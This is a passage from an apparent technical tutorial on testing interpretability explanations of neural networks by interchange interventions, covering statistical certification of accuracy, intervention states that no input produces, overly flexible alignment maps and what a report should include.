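A more efficient version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true accuracy could be 0.9, the researcher tracks an imaginary gambler whose money is multiplied by 1.05 after each match and by 0.55 after each mismatch. If the accuracy is 0.9, the bets are fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The chance that the gambler ever has 20 times the starting money is then at most 1 in 20. The gambler reaches that amount after 62 matches in a row, so the researcher can then reject an accuracy of 0.9 or less. Asiaee's method adjusts the bets as results come in, and it needed 64 tests to certify an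 accuracy of at least 90% for an exact copy of a network.

Asiaee then applied the method to simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. An intervention has a fixed probability of replacing each of these units' values with the value that unit takes on another image. This probability is 10% in one set of tests and 50% in another.

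| How the 256 units were obtained | Accuracy at 10% | Tests needed to certify 90% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

A certificate of "at least 90%" from the milder tests is valid for those tests but not for the harsher ones, where all three versions fall below 70%. More sampling wouldn't change this, because the two columns estimate different quantities.

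The method also works for activation patching. In GPT-2 Small, restoring 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour on a task about names. About 100 to 120 tests were enough to certify 90% recovery for each set of heads.

A researcher who suspects that an explanation is less accurate for certain interventions may want to sample more of them. Asiaee allows this by giving over-sampled interventions less weight, so that the average still estimates the original θ. In a comparison over five runs, however, ordinary random sampling required the lowest median number of tests, both to certify a good explanation and to reject a bad one.

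Certifying an average accuracy doesn't correct a badly chosen average. Someone could correctly certify that the toy network's accuracy is at least 80% over uniformly drawn pairs, even though h alone doesn't store S. The simplest way to certify each of K groups at once is to allow each an error probability of δ/K. This takes more tests, especially for realisations that rarely come up, but it prevents high accuracy on common realisations from masking low accuracy on rare ones.

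### States that no input produces

Even a perfect score can mislead if the interventions put the network into states that never arise in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the ordinary states for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

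The effect also appeared in measurements of three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a variant of DAS. Each method produced states that differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary states differ among themselves.

#### The dispute over subspace patching

The concern goes back to a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. They showed that a swap can combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a "dormant" one, which never varies between inputs but would affect the output if it did.

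For example, suppose the first coordinate of a layer is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second coordinate is always 0, but the output would change if it were 1. Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. But if a researcher swaps the direction halfway between them, with a base of (−1, 0) and a source of (1, 0), DAS adds (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), which changes the output. The researcher might conclude that this direction stores the variable, although the network never uses it that way.

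Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't inherently wrong just because it uses directions with no effect of their own, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A network may spread a variable over many directions, and a swap can move some that don't matter along with those that do.

#### When an unusual state matters

Grant and colleagues take a position between the two, in which whether an unusual state is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. If the rest of the network responds only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on the output, even if 5 never occurs together with the other activations. This change is harmless to a claim about which activations control the output, but it may matter to a claim about the individual steps in between.

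Their example of a harmful case is a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. Ordinary A inputs activate one of two hidden units, and no ordinary input activates a third. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two B inputs makes the network answer "A" both times, so the intervention always succeeds. For one input, the change works through a unit that ordinary A inputs also activate, but for the other it works only through the third unit, a route the network never normally takes.

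Such a state can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces the answer "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, even though those contexts alone would not produce C. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss these errors.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS that pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended macro values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the accuracy. In a simulated task, training with the penalty alone reduced a measure of the gap between altered and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with a smaller gap also tended to work better on a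 new set of classes.

The improvement on new classes is a practical reason to use the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the altered states are realistic, because an average can be a state that no input produces, as with mean replacement in the toy network. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap doesn't rule out hidden routes, and that they have no general way to tell harmful gaps from harmless ones.

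### Maps that can fit anything

The map in DAS is a rotation, but the definition of an abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks may store variables in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, allowing any reversible map makes it possible to align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it.

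The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, so a map can tell them apart. It can then describe each activation in two parts, the value of the macro variable and everything else about the input. A swap may combine "S = 1" with the remaining details of an input for which S is 0. No input produces this combination, so the map is free to translate it into any activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. (The proof also assumes that every layer has some activation for every possible output, that the inputs can be listed, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order.)

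#### Aligning untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as the maps, since a proof that such maps exist doesn't show that they can be found. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations had located the intermediate checks in the early layers of a three-layer network, but accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer. With the more flexible maps, the drop disappeared. These maps even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

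The test was repeated with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is Juana. The macro variable records the order of the names.

| Pythia model | Can it do the task? | Result with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, random weights | no | 100% |
| 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | no | alignment possible, but less accurate |
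| 410 million parameters, throughout training | only after about 3,000 steps | close to 100% at every stage |

If a network that can't do the task gets a perfect score, the score must come from the map, so it isn't evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. With rotations as the maps, however, the accuracy for the largest model rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

The flexible maps failed on the equality-task algorithm that stores the first shape, where accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to find this alignment.

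#### Replies

One defence is to test the map on inputs unlike its training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new examples with the same names isn't enough, because the maps passed that test.

Another option is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. If that holds generally, linear maps would miss few causal variables. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because it requires assuming how networks store information, which is part of what researchers hope to discover.

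Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* describes a language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron. A researcher who swaps a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the one that controls verb number can make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". The arithmetic is the same as in the dormant example above, but the model ordinarily uses the direction that changes the output, so checking for dormant directions wouldn't reveal the problem. The paper reports that DAS found false features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

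In the gender example, the mistake shows up on ordinary inputs. The false algorithm predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter", while the model writes "is". A false algorithm that matches the model on ordinary inputs would be harder to catch.

### What to report

A report of an interchange test needs enough detail for a reader to work out what the average could be hiding. For the toy network, it could look like this:

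| Item | Toy network |
|---|---|
| Base inputs | all eight, equally often |
| Source inputs | all eight, equally often, drawn independently of the base |
| Realisation weights | S = 0: all on h = 0; S = 1: 2/3 on h = 1 and 1/3 on h = 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 54 of 64 pairs (84%) |
| Accuracy by realisation | 100% for h = 0, 87.5% for h = 1, 62.5% for h = 2 |
| Worst groups | c = 1 in the base, with h = 2 copied into ab = 0 (0 of 6) or h = 1 into ab = 1 (0 of 4) |
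| States that no input produces | 24 pairs, including all ten failures |
| Maps searched | one: h = 0 means S = 0, and h = 1 or 2 means S = 1 |

If the researcher sampled the pairs, they should report a margin of error and whether that margin accounts for early stopping. They should also report how many inputs they dropped because the network answered them wrongly, since dropping them changes the distribution of bases. If the researcher trained a map, it is useful to compare its accuracy with that of the same kind of map on an untrained network, since a score of 95% means little if random weights give 90%.

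In a large network, almost every source produces a slightly different activation, so a table with one row for each realisation would have almost as many rows as there are sources. The researcher has to group the realisations, for instance by a property of the source or by bucketing the activations. If groups are chosen because their accuracy was very low or very high in a sample, their accuracy in that sample will usually be more extreme than their true accuracy. The researcher can avoid this bias by forming the groups on one half of the data and measuring their accuracy on the other.
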